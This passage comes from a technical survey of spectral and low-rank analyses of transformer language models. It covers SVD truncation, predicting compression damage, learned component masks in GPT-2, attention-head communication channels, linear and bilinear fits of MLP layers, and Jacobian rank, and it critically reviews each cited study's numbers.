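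As a control, Sanyal and colleagues also ranked components by singular value alone in layers four to seven of RoBERTa (counting from zero) on the news questions, keeping the same share of the total. This kept roughly ten more components per head, but F1 was 20.73, compared with 59.77 for the data-aware ranking and 70.81 for the original model. The number of components a layer appears to need therefore also depends on the order in which they are deleted, and a bad ranking can inflate it.

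For the last four layers of RoBERTa, F1 varied by only 0.25 as the sample used to compute the ranking grew from 100 examples to 19,548.

### Can the spectrum predict the damage?

Running a large model at many ranks takes a lot of compute, so a formula that used the weights to predict the damage would be useful. In April 2026 Xu tested 42 hand-written formulas, and others found by automatic search, on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 270 million to 27 billion. Xu fitted each formula's coefficients on all but one of the compressed models, then predicted the damage to the one left out. After repeating this for every compressed model, Xu correlated the predictions with the actual damage. The table gives the best correlation for each case.

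| Outcome | Plain SVD | ASVD | SVD-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all results pooled | 0.280 | 0.773 | 0.674 |
| Accuracy, only attention compressed | 0.465 | 0.890 | 0.536 |
| Accuracy, only MLPs compressed | 0.298 | 0.839 | 0.756 |
| Perplexity, all results pooled | −0.113 | 0.010 | 0.093 |
| Perplexity, only attention compressed | 0.622 | 0.498 | 0.592 |
| Perplexity, only MLPs compressed | 0.046 | 0.579 | 0.736 |

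The best results, 0.890 and 0.839, come from multiplying the average stable rank by γ, the share of parameters kept. Both are for ASVD, which in this experiment set how much to truncate each layer by measuring perplexity on WikiText-2, so the model had already been run on text before the formula was applied. When ASVD used stable rank to set the truncation instead, the pooled correlation for accuracy fell from 0.773 to 0.441. For plain SVD, the method closest to the truncation test in this section, the correlation was 0.280, so the formula accounted for about 8 percent of the variation.

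Choosing the best of many formulas also makes the results look better than they are. Leaving out one compressed model at a time tests a formula's coefficients, but not the choice of that formula over dozens of others. With plain SVD, correlations for single tasks reached 0.91 to 0.95 when both layer types were compressed, and I expect them to be somewhat lower on a new family of models.

Xu's explanation of the formula also has a gap. Xu treats γ as a measure of how aggressive the compression is, but γ is the share of parameters kept, so it falls as compression gets more aggressive. A regression can fit a coefficient of either sign, so the good fit for ASVD doesn't confirm the explanation.

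Xu's account of why MLPs are harder to predict is more convincing. Along an attention head's value path, truncation errors pass through matrix products, so the sizes of the matrices and of their errors limit the damage. A gated MLP multiplies two numbers g and u for each neuron. If truncation changes them by Δg and Δu, the product changes by

gΔu + uΔg + ΔgΔu.

With Δg = 0 and Δu = 1, the error is 0 when g is 0 and 10 when g is 10. The same truncation can therefore be harmless for one input and harmful for another, and no statistic computed from the weights alone can distinguish the two cases.

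Energy shares of activations are no more reliable as predictors. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, projected GPT-2's residual stream onto its strongest directions in blocks 3 to 8. Keeping 256 of 768 directions preserved about 99.9 percent of the variance, but perplexity rose from 47 to 145. Keeping eight directions preserved about 95 percent of the variance, but perplexity rose to 3,441. For now, spectral statistics can help decide which truncations to try first, but measuring their effect requires running the model.

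### Why one-layer and whole-model counts differ

Truncating one matrix measures how many components that matrix needs when the rest of the model is intact. The model can still fail if every matrix is truncated at once to the rank that seemed sufficient when it was tested alone.

Simple addition accounts for part of this. A model with 32 blocks and six matrices per block has 192 matrices. Suppose that truncating any one of them raises the average loss by 0.01, which takes perplexity from 5 to 5.05. If the increases add up, truncating all of them raises the loss by 1.92 and perplexity to about 34. Keeping the total increase to 0.01 would limit each truncation to 1/192 of that, so each matrix would have to keep more components.

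Truncating layers together can also do more damage than the separate truncations do in total. Sanyal and colleagues truncated three image models in groups of three or four layers, then truncated all the layers at the same threshold. The table compares the sum of the separate losses with the loss from truncating all the layers at once.

| Model | Original score | Separate losses, added up | Loss with all layers truncated |
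|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (classification accuracy) | 81.08 | 19.6 | 33.2 |
| Swin-B (classification accuracy) | 84.71 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| DPT-Large (segmentation score) | 45.99 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

In the two classifiers, the combined loss was roughly one and a half times the sum of the individual layers' losses. In DPT-Large, which labels each pixel of an image, the combined loss was close to that sum, so not every model shows this interaction between layers.

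The interaction arises partly because truncation changes the inputs of later layers. The error from an early layer stays in the residual stream and reaches every later layer, so those layers receive inputs that differ from the ones on which their own truncation seemed harmless. Salfati observed this when replacing whole blocks of Mistral 7B with linear maps. Replacing the last block raised perplexity by 1.71, while replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151. The maps also fitted progressively worse, with R² falling from 0.94 to 0.60. The mechanism is the same as in truncation, although replacing a block is a more drastic change than truncating a matrix, and the test used only 16 samples of text.

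Redundancy between layers has a similar effect. If two layers can each supply the same information, truncating either one alone does little harm, so both get a low count, even though truncating both removes the information. Odema and colleagues recompute each layer's decomposition after compressing the earlier layers. This can adapt the decomposition to the changed inputs, but it can't restore information that no remaining component carries.

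## Selecting the components that matter for one task

GPT-2 Small should continue the prompt "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he", or with "she" if the name is Mary. In both head 11.7 and head 10.9 (head 7 in block 11 and head 9 in block 10, counting from zero), the strongest OV component writes towards feminine pronouns. Ahmad and colleagues recorded how active each component was on both kinds of prompt. Multiplying this activity by the component's singular value gives the average amount it writes.

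| Strongest OV component of | Singular value | Written on "he" prompts | Written on "she" prompts | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 11.7 | 22.07 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 0.00001 |
| Head 10.9 | 9.15 | −2.5 | 6.0 | 1.00 |

The component in head 11.7 has the larger singular value, but it pushes towards feminine pronouns almost equally on every prompt, so it can't help the model choose a pronoun. The output of the component in head 10.9 changes by 8.5 units between the two kinds of prompt, about twenty times as much as that of the component in head 11.7. Ranking the two by the size of their output on real inputs would also wrongly put head 11.7 first, because this measure counts constant output as much as output that varies. The learned weights in the last column come from a method that selects components by their effect on the model's predictions.

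### Learning a weight for every component

Ahmad and colleagues used three tasks. In the indirect-object task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the greater-than task, it should complete "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with any two digits above 14. The third is the pronoun task above. The method is the same for each:

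1. Decompose the QK and OV matrices of all 144 heads and both matrices of all 12 MLP layers, with biases folded in. Going by the ranks of these matrices, this gives about 37,000 components.
2. Attach a weight mₖ between 0 and 1 to each component. The model's own parameters stay frozen.
3. Pair each prompt with a corrupted one, a slightly changed version with a different correct answer, and store the model's activations on it.
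4. Run the model with the weighted components and compute the loss KL(p‖pₘ) + λ Σₖ mₖ, where p is the original model's prediction, pₘ is the weighted model's, and λ is 0.00015.
5. Adjust the weights by gradient descent on 1,000 or 2,000 prompts, and stop when the loss on separate prompts levels off.
6. Count a component as kept if its weight is above 0.01.

The second term of the loss penalizes each component in use. A component at full weight adds 0.00015, so keeping it lowers the loss only if it reduces the KL divergence by more than that. A smaller λ would keep more components and reproduce the model more closely, so the component counts depend on λ. A component at 2 percent of its strength also counts the same as one at full strength.

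| Task | Components kept | Kept, relative to matrix width | KL divergence | Accuracy (original model) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.68% | 1.34% | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.70 ± 0.07 (0.79 ± 0.05) | 0.77 ± 0.06 |
| Greater-than | 4.79% | 0.74% | 0.23 ± 0.03 | not reported | 0.33 ± 0.06 |
| Gender pronoun | 3.19% | 0.49% | 0.13 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.04 (0.77 ± 0.04) | 0.86 ± 0.07 |

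The first percentage is the meaningful one because the second also counts directions that the head width rules out. The selection keeps about 3,200 components for the indirect-object task, or ten per matrix on average. It keeps about 1,800 for the greater-than task and about 1,200 for the pronoun task.

The match with the original model is only moderate. A KL divergence of 0.21 means that tokens that are likely under the original model lose about 19 percent of their probability on average (geometric mean). Exact match appears to be the share of prompts on which both models rank the same token first, so their top tokens differ on almost a quarter of prompts in the indirect-object task.

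On the greater-than task they disagree on two thirds. This may be less of a failure than it sounds, because many different years are correct and a small change in the probabilities can alter which one comes first. The KL divergence is also close to that of the indirect-object task. But the table gives no accuracy figure, so it doesn't show that the selected components can still compare years. Ahmad and colleagues describe the impact of pruning on this task as minimal, which is more than these numbers support.

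They also report that the selected components give a much lower KL divergence than equally simple alternatives, such as the top k components by singular value or a random set. They give no figures for this comparison, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

### What an unselected component still does

In the OV and MLP matrices, a weight of zero doesn't delete a component. Component k writes

sₖ [mₖ (vₖ·x) + (1 − mₖ)(vₖ·x′)] uₖ,

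where x is the input on the real prompt and x′ is the stored input from the corrupted one. At mₖ = 0, the component still writes everything it wrote on the corrupted prompt.

This is why the strongest component of head 11.7 could get a weight near zero. It writes about 17 units towards feminine pronouns whether the name is David or Mary, so swapping one prompt's value for the other's changes almost nothing. Deleting the component instead would remove those 17 units from every prompt, which could change many predictions.

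If all the weights in these matrices were zero, each layer would produce the same output as on the corrupted prompt, and the model would give roughly that prompt's answer. The selected components therefore don't have to supply information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that a name should come next in the indirect-object task. The 9 percent are the components whose contribution has to differ between the two prompts, and a layer may need many others to produce sensible text. The count also depends on the corrupted prompt, since the selected components would have to supply more if the two prompts had less in common.

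The substitution keeps later layers' inputs close to normal, which matters because deleting components can break a model just by making those inputs unfamiliar. But it doesn't establish behavioural sufficiency in the sense used for truncation, which removes the unselected components.

The QK matrices are an exception. Ahmad and colleagues delete the unselected components of these matrices, because mixing scores from two prompts inside one softmax could produce misleading attention patterns. The percentages in the table therefore combine counts based on deletion with counts based on substitution.

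In a separate experiment, Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the selected components control the pronoun. They replaced each gender-related OV component's activity with its average on prompts of the opposite gender, and added the resulting change to the final residual stream.

| Strength of the change | "He" predictions that became "she" | "She" predictions that became "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (natural) | 83.5% | 4.7% |
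| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The components clearly influence the choice of pronoun, but at their natural strength they rarely turn "she" into "he", so other parts of the model must also support "she". Ahmad and colleagues emphasise that the components can flip the pronoun every time, but this requires amplifying them beyond their natural strength.

### Three components of head 9.6

Head 9.6 is a "name mover" in the indirect-object task, meaning it attends to earlier names and copies them to the output. Ahmad and colleagues interpret three of its QK components, numbered from the largest singular value down.

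| Component | Learned weight | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | The first token, 20 to 25 times as high as later ones | All later tokens |
| 7 | 0.64 | Names (3.52 on average) | Verbs such as "went" and "gave" (−4.44 on average) |
| 28 | 0.97 | Names at first mention (4.05 to 5.68) | "The", "to" and "of" (0.15 to 1.93) |

They call these functions sequence initialisation, separation of entities from actions, and entity salience. Component 28 has the highest weight of the three, and truncation to rank 27 would have deleted it. The label "entity salience" is imprecise, because the word "and" scores between 2.92 and 3.85 on this component, while some names score only 2.07 at their second mention. The three functions are also less independent than they appear in the decomposition, because the head adds the scores of all its components before applying the softmax.

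A component can also have a suitable-looking pattern without being needed for the task. In head 9.1, component 26 gives its highest score to the year digits that matter for the greater-than task in 90.9 percent of prompts, but its learned weight is 0.00003. Component 32 does so in only 72.7 percent of prompts and has a weight of 1.00. Several components of this head pick out the same digits, so some are probably redundant. The penalty removes those whose absence least harms the model's performance, and a different set might work about as well.

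*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found something similar when it split weight matrices into learned pieces instead of spectral components. One query piece was strongly active on forms of the verb "to be" but mattered on only some of them. A query piece can affect attention only if an earlier token activates a matching key piece.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They analyse each matrix separately, which may hide functions that arise from interactions between layers. They tested only GPT-2 Small on three standard tasks, and their method doesn't fully establish what each component causes. The masks can only scale existing components, so if a task uses a direction halfway between two of them, the mask has to keep both. They also assume, without formal justification, that spectral components correspond to meaningful steps of the computation.

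### Channels between heads

Spectral components can also show how one head passes information to another. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) started with heads that earlier work had linked to the indirect-object task. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and inhibition heads pass this on to mover head 9.9, which then attends less to "John" and copies "Mary".

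A composition score was used to find the directions that carry the signal. The score is the Frobenius norm of the product of two weight matrices divided by the product of their separate norms, and a high score means that the second matrix strongly reads what the first one writes. The score was too noisy to distinguish known partners from random heads when computed between whole heads, but it was much clearer when computed between one OV component of an inhibition head and the QK matrix of the mover head. The third-largest component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average. The seventh-largest component stood out in head 7.9, and the second-largest in head 8.10.

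Merullo and colleagues computed these scores without running the model, then tested the components in three ways. Their main measure was the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the other name. This difference averaged about 0.7 in the unedited model.

- **Deleting one component.** Setting the singular value of the best-scoring component in one inhibition head to zero generally lowered the measure by 7 to 14 percent. Head 7.3 was an exception, with little effect.
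- **Keeping one component per inhibition head.** With only the best-scoring components left, the measure was 0.3. With only the largest by singular value, it was 0.04.
- **Swapping the signal between two prompts.** Exchanging the activity along these directions between nearly identical prompts removed 97.5 percent of the model's preference for the correct name, and changed the answer in 35 percent of cases.

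The second test provides the numbers that Ahmad and colleagues leave out. Choosing components by their connection to the next head preserves over seven times as much of the effect as choosing the same number by size. But a single component per head is not enough to reproduce the behaviour, because it preserves an effect of only 0.3, less than half of the full 0.7.

The signal encodes position. Scaling one component of head 8.10 made the mover head avoid either the first or the second name, regardless of what the names were. With three inhibition components, Merullo and colleagues could direct the mover head within longer lists of objects. This raised accuracy from 64 to 86 percent on a task where the model has to name the missing item from a list of three. Because they set the components using the position of the correct answer, the gain shows that the channel can steer the choice, but it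 doesn't show that the model had already worked out the answer.

Some connections are less narrow. The duplicate-token head 3.0 communicates with the inhibition heads mainly through two OV components. No component stood out in the connection between previous-token heads and induction heads, where the signal enters through the keys.

### Components behind a single attention score

Even a single head can use different components for different inputs. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) split each attention score in GPT-2 Small into the contributions of the head's 64 QK components. They treated the largest set of contributions whose sum was zero or less as noise and counted the rest. On 256 indirect-object prompts, the count was typically 20 or fewer and often two or three. It was also small on short excerpts from the Pile.

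The counts vary with what a head does:

- Previous-token head 4.11 mostly used one component.
- Inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six.
- Mover head 9.9 had 12 components that each appeared in at least 100 cases.
- Duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad set, as one would expect of a head that has to check whether two tokens are identical.

In the last case, the number of components needed again depends heavily on the matrix. Head 3.0 needs many QK components to detect a duplicate but writes the result mainly through two OV components.

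These counts leave out contributions that cancel. Suppose three components contribute 5, 4 and −4 to a score, for a total of 5. The rule treats the last two as noise and counts one component. But deleting the third component would raise the score from 5 to 9, so it matters. Franco and Crovella observe that strong negative contributions help determine when a head does not attend to a token. When a head wasn't attending strongly, it used an entirely different set of components.

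The selected components were tested by removing what an earlier head wrote along them, or by adding it a second time. The control was the same edit on an equal number of randomly chosen components of the receiving head. Removing the signal usually made the model worse at the task, and boosting the signal usually made the model better. The edits were small, and the residual vectors before and after typically had a cosine similarity above 0.999. Later layers sometimes compensated for the change. The study covered only cases where a head put more than half of its attention on one token other than the first.

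Softmax responds to differences between scores, so Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, switched to relative attention, which is one token's score minus the average score of the others. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, then counted the fewest components whose contributions add up to at least the relative attention. In the heads that Pythia-160M uses for the indirect-object task, the count was typically one to four, though it has the same problem with cancellation. Some of the largest contributions came from components with the smallest singular values, which confirms that a few dominant singular values don't explain the result. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed the concentration in a few components.

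They also offer part of the justification that Ahmad and colleagues said was missing. They prove that the trained QK matrix has rank one if the head only has to respond when one feature is present in the query token and another in the key token. Its singular vectors point exactly along those two features when features are spread evenly over all directions, and approximately along them when features are correlated. In a small simulated model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the match also held for 20 pairs of features at once. The theory is weaker for heads that respond to more features than their width allows, where some features have to share components.

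*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) refined the tracing and applied it to all three tasks in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The method splits the output of every earlier head and MLP layer along the receiving head's QK components. It then removes the most influential pieces one at a time until the attention on a token falls below a threshold. For models with rotary encoding, it applies the rotation to the token vectors, so each head keeps a single QK matrix.

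Most of the signals found this way used only one component. However, this method only tests whether a contribution is necessary. Removing it may be enough to stop a head from attending to a token even if it could not have produced the attention alone. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, circuits averaged 154 signals per prompt. This count can't be compared directly with the 3,200 components kept by the learned masks, which cover a whole set of prompts and include the MLP matrices.

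Changing the prompt's format also changed the signals. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups depending on whether the correct name came first or second. Mover head 9.9 was in both groups but received markedly different signals in each. In Pythia-160M, the circuits were grouped by the wording of the sentence instead. A single mask trained on all these prompts has to keep every component required for any of them, so it can be much larger than the set the model uses for one sentence.

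## Approximating a whole nonlinear layer with a low-rank linear map

The spectral components counted so far belong to single matrices. An MLP layer has a nonlinearity between its two matrices, so no count for W_in or W_out alone describes what the layer does from input to output. To get one matrix for the whole layer that we can decompose, we can either fit the best linear map from recorded inputs to recorded outputs or take the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives at one input.

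The fitted linear map and the Jacobian can be very different, because the fit depends on the whole sample of text while the Jacobian depends only on the input where it is computed. The earlier two-neuron layer, for example, computes the absolute value of x. If its inputs are spread evenly around zero, the best linear fit is a constant and R² is 0. If nearly all its inputs are positive, the best fit is x itself and R² is close to 1. In both cases, the Jacobian is 1 at every positive input and −1 at every negative one.

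### Reduced-rank regression

Reduced-rank regression finds the best linear map of each rank:

1. Record the layer's input x and output y on many tokens, and set some of the text aside.
2. Subtract the mean input and the mean output. Solve for the best map of any rank, W* = E[yxᵀ]C⁻¹, where C = E[xxᵀ].
3. Apply W* to the recorded inputs and take the SVD of these fitted outputs. The output singular vectors u₁, u₂ and so on are the directions along which the fitted outputs vary most.
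4. For each k, form Wₖ = UₖUₖᵀW*, where the columns of Uₖ are the first k of these directions.
5. On the text set aside, find the smallest k for which Wₖ reaches 90 percent of the R² of W*.

This works because the errors of W* are uncorrelated with the inputs. For any matrix B, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E‖y − Bx‖² = E‖y − W*x‖² + E‖(W* − B)x‖².

The first part is the same for every B. Minimising the second part over matrices of rank k is the data-weighted problem from earlier, with W* in place of a weight matrix.

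The tolerance in the last step is relative to the linear fit, not to the layer. If W* explains 22 percent of the output variance, a map that explains 20 percent can pass, and we could then infer little about the layer from a low rank.

### Thirty-six MLP layers

In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fitted linear maps to every MLP layer of three small models (GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m). Each model has 12 blocks and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Whipp used about 15,000 tokens of WikiText-2 per layer and held out a fifth of them to measure R².

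| Block | R², GPT-2 | R², Pythia | R², llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The three models share no simple pattern across depth. GPT-2 and Pythia have the same size and activation function (GELU), so neither determines how linear a layer is. Whipp concludes that linearity is learned rather than set by the architecture. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways, such as whether attention and MLP layers run in sequence or in parallel. Training one architecture twice from different random starts would be a cleaner test.

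The overall pattern of R² values across layers is stable across texts. The values on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with those on WikiText-2, although the values for single layers changed by up to 0.20. Some individual values are less stable. For block 10 of GPT-2, Whipp reports 0.67 in the table above, 0.74 with about twice as many tokens, and 0.43 ± 0.06 in a cross-validation that rotated the held-out text.

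The fitting method also affects how linear a layer appears. Whipp solved for W* exactly, which gave an R² of 0.95 on block 1 of GPT-2. Gradient descent reached only 0.25 after 3,000 steps and needed about 50,000 to match the exact solution, so stopping early would have made a nearly linear layer look strongly nonlinear.

### One direction or several hundred

Layers with similar R² values need very different numbers of directions. The table also gives the median R² over the 768 output coordinates, which counts each coordinate equally regardless of how much it varies.

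| MLP layer | R² of the full map | Median R² per coordinate | Rank for 90% of the R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Pythia, block 3 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Pythia, block 11 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 4 |
| llama, block 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 |
| Pythia, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |

Whipp reports that some well-fitted layers need about 1 to 6 directions while others need about 190 to 380, and attributes the low ranks to outlier features. To see how an outlier could have this effect, suppose one output coordinate has 160,000 times the variance of each of the other 767. If a linear map predicts that coordinate perfectly and the others with an R² of only 0.16, the overall R² is 0.996. One direction is then enough to pass the test, even though the map predicts the other 767 coordinates poorly.

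Massive activations may also contribute to the rank-one result. Whipp cut the text into sequences of 128 tokens, and an early MLP layer can make the first token's vector extremely long. A linear map that only distinguished first tokens from the rest would then explain most of the variance. Refitting without the first token of each sequence would show how much of the result remains.

Pythia's last layer is different because the full map predicts most of its coordinates well. But the median is for the full map, so it doesn't show that four directions would do the same.

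### What swapping the layers costs

Whipp also put the full-rank linear maps into the models, one layer at a time, and measured perplexity on WikiText-2.

| Layer replaced | R² | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| GPT-2, block 10 | 0.67 | 5.5 |
| Pythia, block 0 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia, block 1 | 0.45 | 63 |
| Pythia, block 10 | 0.86 | 12 |
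| llama, block 0 | 0.96 | 76 |
| llama, block 3 | 0.98 | 40 |
| llama, block 10 | 0.56 | 8.8 |

The original perplexity was about 64 for GPT-2 and 41 for llama. Replacing llama's first MLP layer with a linear map nearly tripled its perplexity, even though the map had an R² of 0.96. Replacing block 10, which the linear map fits far worse, raised perplexity much less. R² is therefore a poor predictor of whether a linear map can replace a layer.

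None of these swaps used a low-rank map. Whipp expects the low-rank layers to compress further, to nearly rank one, but the perplexities above don't test that. A swap can also have little effect on perplexity because the layer contributes little, even if it isn't linear. Replacing the layer with its mean output would distinguish these cases.

Results from a larger model, TinyLlama-1.1B, show why this control matters. In the two MLP layers tested, the linear maps explained only 4 to 7 percent of the variance, hardly more than a constant would. Yet the swaps raised perplexity by only 2.9 to 5.1, from 19.8. The low R² may partly reflect a shortage of data. If Whipp fitted these maps on the same 12,000 to 24,000 tokens as the others, least squares with 2,048 inputs would give an R² of roughly −0.1 to −0.2 on a coordinate with no linear relation to the input. The median coordinate's R² was −0.02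 in one layer and −0.21 in the other.

Further training doesn't make the linear maps perform as well as the original layers given the same training. After 200 training steps on WikiText-2, replacing block 1 of GPT-2 with a linear map gave a perplexity 6.9 below that of the original model, but training the original layer in the same way lowered perplexity by 20.7.

### Maps from one block to the next

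Two other methods fit linear maps between successive states of the model instead of to a single MLP layer. *CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) counted the singular values of each map above a threshold relative to the largest. In GPT-2 on WikiText-103, the count fell to 323 of 768 in layer 3 and rose to 756 in layer 11. This count does not account for how strong the inputs are in each direction, so it can be in the hundreds where Whipp's measure gives one. The maps' error rose with depth, from roughly 10 percent of the output's length in the first layers to 38 percent in the last (reading the paper's figures as percentages).

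*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) fits a single rank-100 linear operator to all of a model's layer transitions, with a separate operator for each of 57 exam subjects and 100 questions per subject. In Qwen2.5-3B, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, the operator's R² was about 0.99 for the middle blocks and slightly negative for the first block.

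Much of this accuracy comes from the similarity between consecutive states of the residual stream. On five subjects, predicting no change gave an average error of 24.5 percent of the vector's length, compared with 19.0 percent for the operator. The operator's R² also compares the error with the vector's full length rather than its deviation from the mean, so any large constant part of the vector raises the R². Whipp's R² has neither advantage, because it covers only what the MLP layer adds and compares the error with deviations from the mean.

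Kayal and Dashti then used the operators' strongest eigenvectors, called modes, to tell subjects apart. With one mode per subject, 44 percent of subjects had a nearest neighbour in their own category, compared with 24 percent by chance. The figure rose to 65 percent with 10 modes and 72 percent with 50, so even matching subjects by category needs more than a few modes.

### When the missing part is a product

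The part of a layer's output that a linear map misses may still have simple structure, so Whipp added a bilinear term of rank 16 to each fitted map. This term computes 16 products, each of two linear functions of the input, and adds each product to the output along its own direction. The median gain in R² was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. The gain was no larger in layers where the linear map left more variance unexplained.

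Whipp interprets the remainder as higher-order or distributed, but the evidence doesn't establish which. Each MLP layer in llama-160m has 3,072 neurons, and every neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the input. A bilinear term with 16 products could therefore miss most of the layer even if each neuron were close to a plain product. In block 1, a nonlinear network with a sixth of the layer's parameters reached an R² of only 0.483, compared with 0.475 for the bilinear term. The bilinear term also helped the model more than its gain in R² suggests. In block 0, it raised R² by 0.002 and reduced the perplexity increase caused by the swap from 76 to 43.

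For one type of layer, no fitting is necessary. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, study MLPs that compute P(Wx ⊙ Vx), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. This is a gated MLP without its nonlinear function. The amount such a layer writes along any chosen output direction is xᵀQx, where

Q = Σₐ cₐ (wₐvₐᵀ + vₐwₐᵀ)/2.

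Here wₐ and vₐ are the weights of neuron a in W and V, and cₐ is the amount that P writes along the chosen direction per unit of that neuron's activity. Q is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors eᵢ with real eigenvalues λᵢ, and

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (eᵢ·x)².

This equation is exact for every input. Each term squares the input's value along one direction, and terms for different directions never interact.

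A layer can have low rank without being even approximately linear. For example, if a layer outputs x₁x₂, the matrix Q has zeros on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½, and these two describe the layer completely. But if x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero, the best linear map has an R² of 0.

Pearce and colleagues found a close match to this pattern in an output feature they picked by hand from a six-layer model trained on children's stories. The feature is active on negations such as "not" and promotes words like "good" as the next word. It needs input from negation features and from features that promote negative words at the same time. Its matrix Q has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, as expected if the layer multiplied "negation" by "negative sentiment".

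They also looked at a broader set of output features, taken from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a layer's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the story model and in two models trained on web text (162 and 335 million parameters), the correlation with a feature's activity averaged about 0.65 using one eigenvector and was above 0.75 for most features using two. On handwritten digits, a handful of eigenvectors per digit preserved nearly all of an image classifier's accuracy.

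The language-model correlations cover only inputs on which the feature is active, and correlations on other inputs are generally lower. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44 percent of the variance unexplained. The result also depends heavily on the autoencoder. When Pearce and colleagues trained one 16 times as long, the mean correlation using two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The low rank therefore depends partly on which output directions one analyzes.

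The whole layer can also need more than two eigenvectors even if two are enough for each feature. The story model's dictionary has 2,048 features, so two eigenvectors for each would give 4,096 directions. Many of these must overlap, because the residual stream has only 512 dimensions.

This decomposition doesn't apply exactly to the gated MLPs in most current models, because they include a nonlinear function. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed that function from TinyLlama-1.1B while fine-tuning it on 400 million tokens. The final loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for the same fine-tuning with the function kept.

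### The Jacobian of one layer

For an MLP layer with ReLU, the Jacobian at input x is

J(x) = W_out D(x) W_in,

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. Its rank is at most the number of active neurons. Two inputs that activate the same neurons have the same Jacobian, while a smooth function such as GELU gives a slightly different Jacobian at every input.

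The Jacobian of a whole block also includes the residual stream, which contributes an identity matrix. If a block added only one spectral component, its Jacobian would be I + suvᵀ, and all but at most two of its singular values would equal one. A block's Jacobian can therefore have a high effective rank just because the residual stream passes through unchanged.

Fernando and Guitchounts (*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, 2026) computed block Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of each of 1,000 WikiText-2 samples. They multiplied the Jacobians of successive blocks to estimate how a small change in an early vector affects the final one. In Llama, the effective rank, computed from squared singular values, was about 436 for the last block alone and 6.7 for all 32 blocks composed. In Gemma, it was 5.9 for all 42 blocks composed.

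### How a product can collapse

Repeatedly multiplying diag(2, 1) by itself shows how this can happen when no single factor has collapsed:

| Factors | Product | Energy in the first component | Effective rank, squared values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | diag(2, 1) | 80% | 1.65 |
| 2 | diag(4, 1) | 94% | 1.25 |
| 5 | diag(32, 1) | 99.9% | 1.01 |
| 32 | diag(4.3 billion, 1) | almost 100% | 1.00 |

The second coordinate still passes through unchanged, whatever the number of factors. The effective rank falls only because the first coordinate grows.

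The collapse doesn't always happen. For example, alternating diag(2, 1) with diag(1, 2) gives diag(2, 2) after two factors, so the two components are equal. Directions in real models also line up less neatly than in the table. In Llama, the 64 strongest output directions of one block overlap with the 64 strongest input directions of the next about as much as random directions would.

OLMo's developers released checkpoints from different stages of training, so Fernando and Guitchounts could separate the drop in rank caused by training from the drop caused by multiplying many matrices. Before training, the effective rank was about 4,006 for the last block and 326 for all blocks composed. After training, the effective rank for all blocks composed was about 42. That is a drop by a factor of about eight, although they describe it as two orders of magnitude.

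The real drop could be larger, because the multiplication kept only 512 singular values, which capped the composed figure at 512, and the untrained model's composed spectrum was nearly flat. Llama's 436 for a single block also appears to come from a truncated spectrum. These figures are more reliable as evidence that training lowers the composed rank than as measurements of how much.

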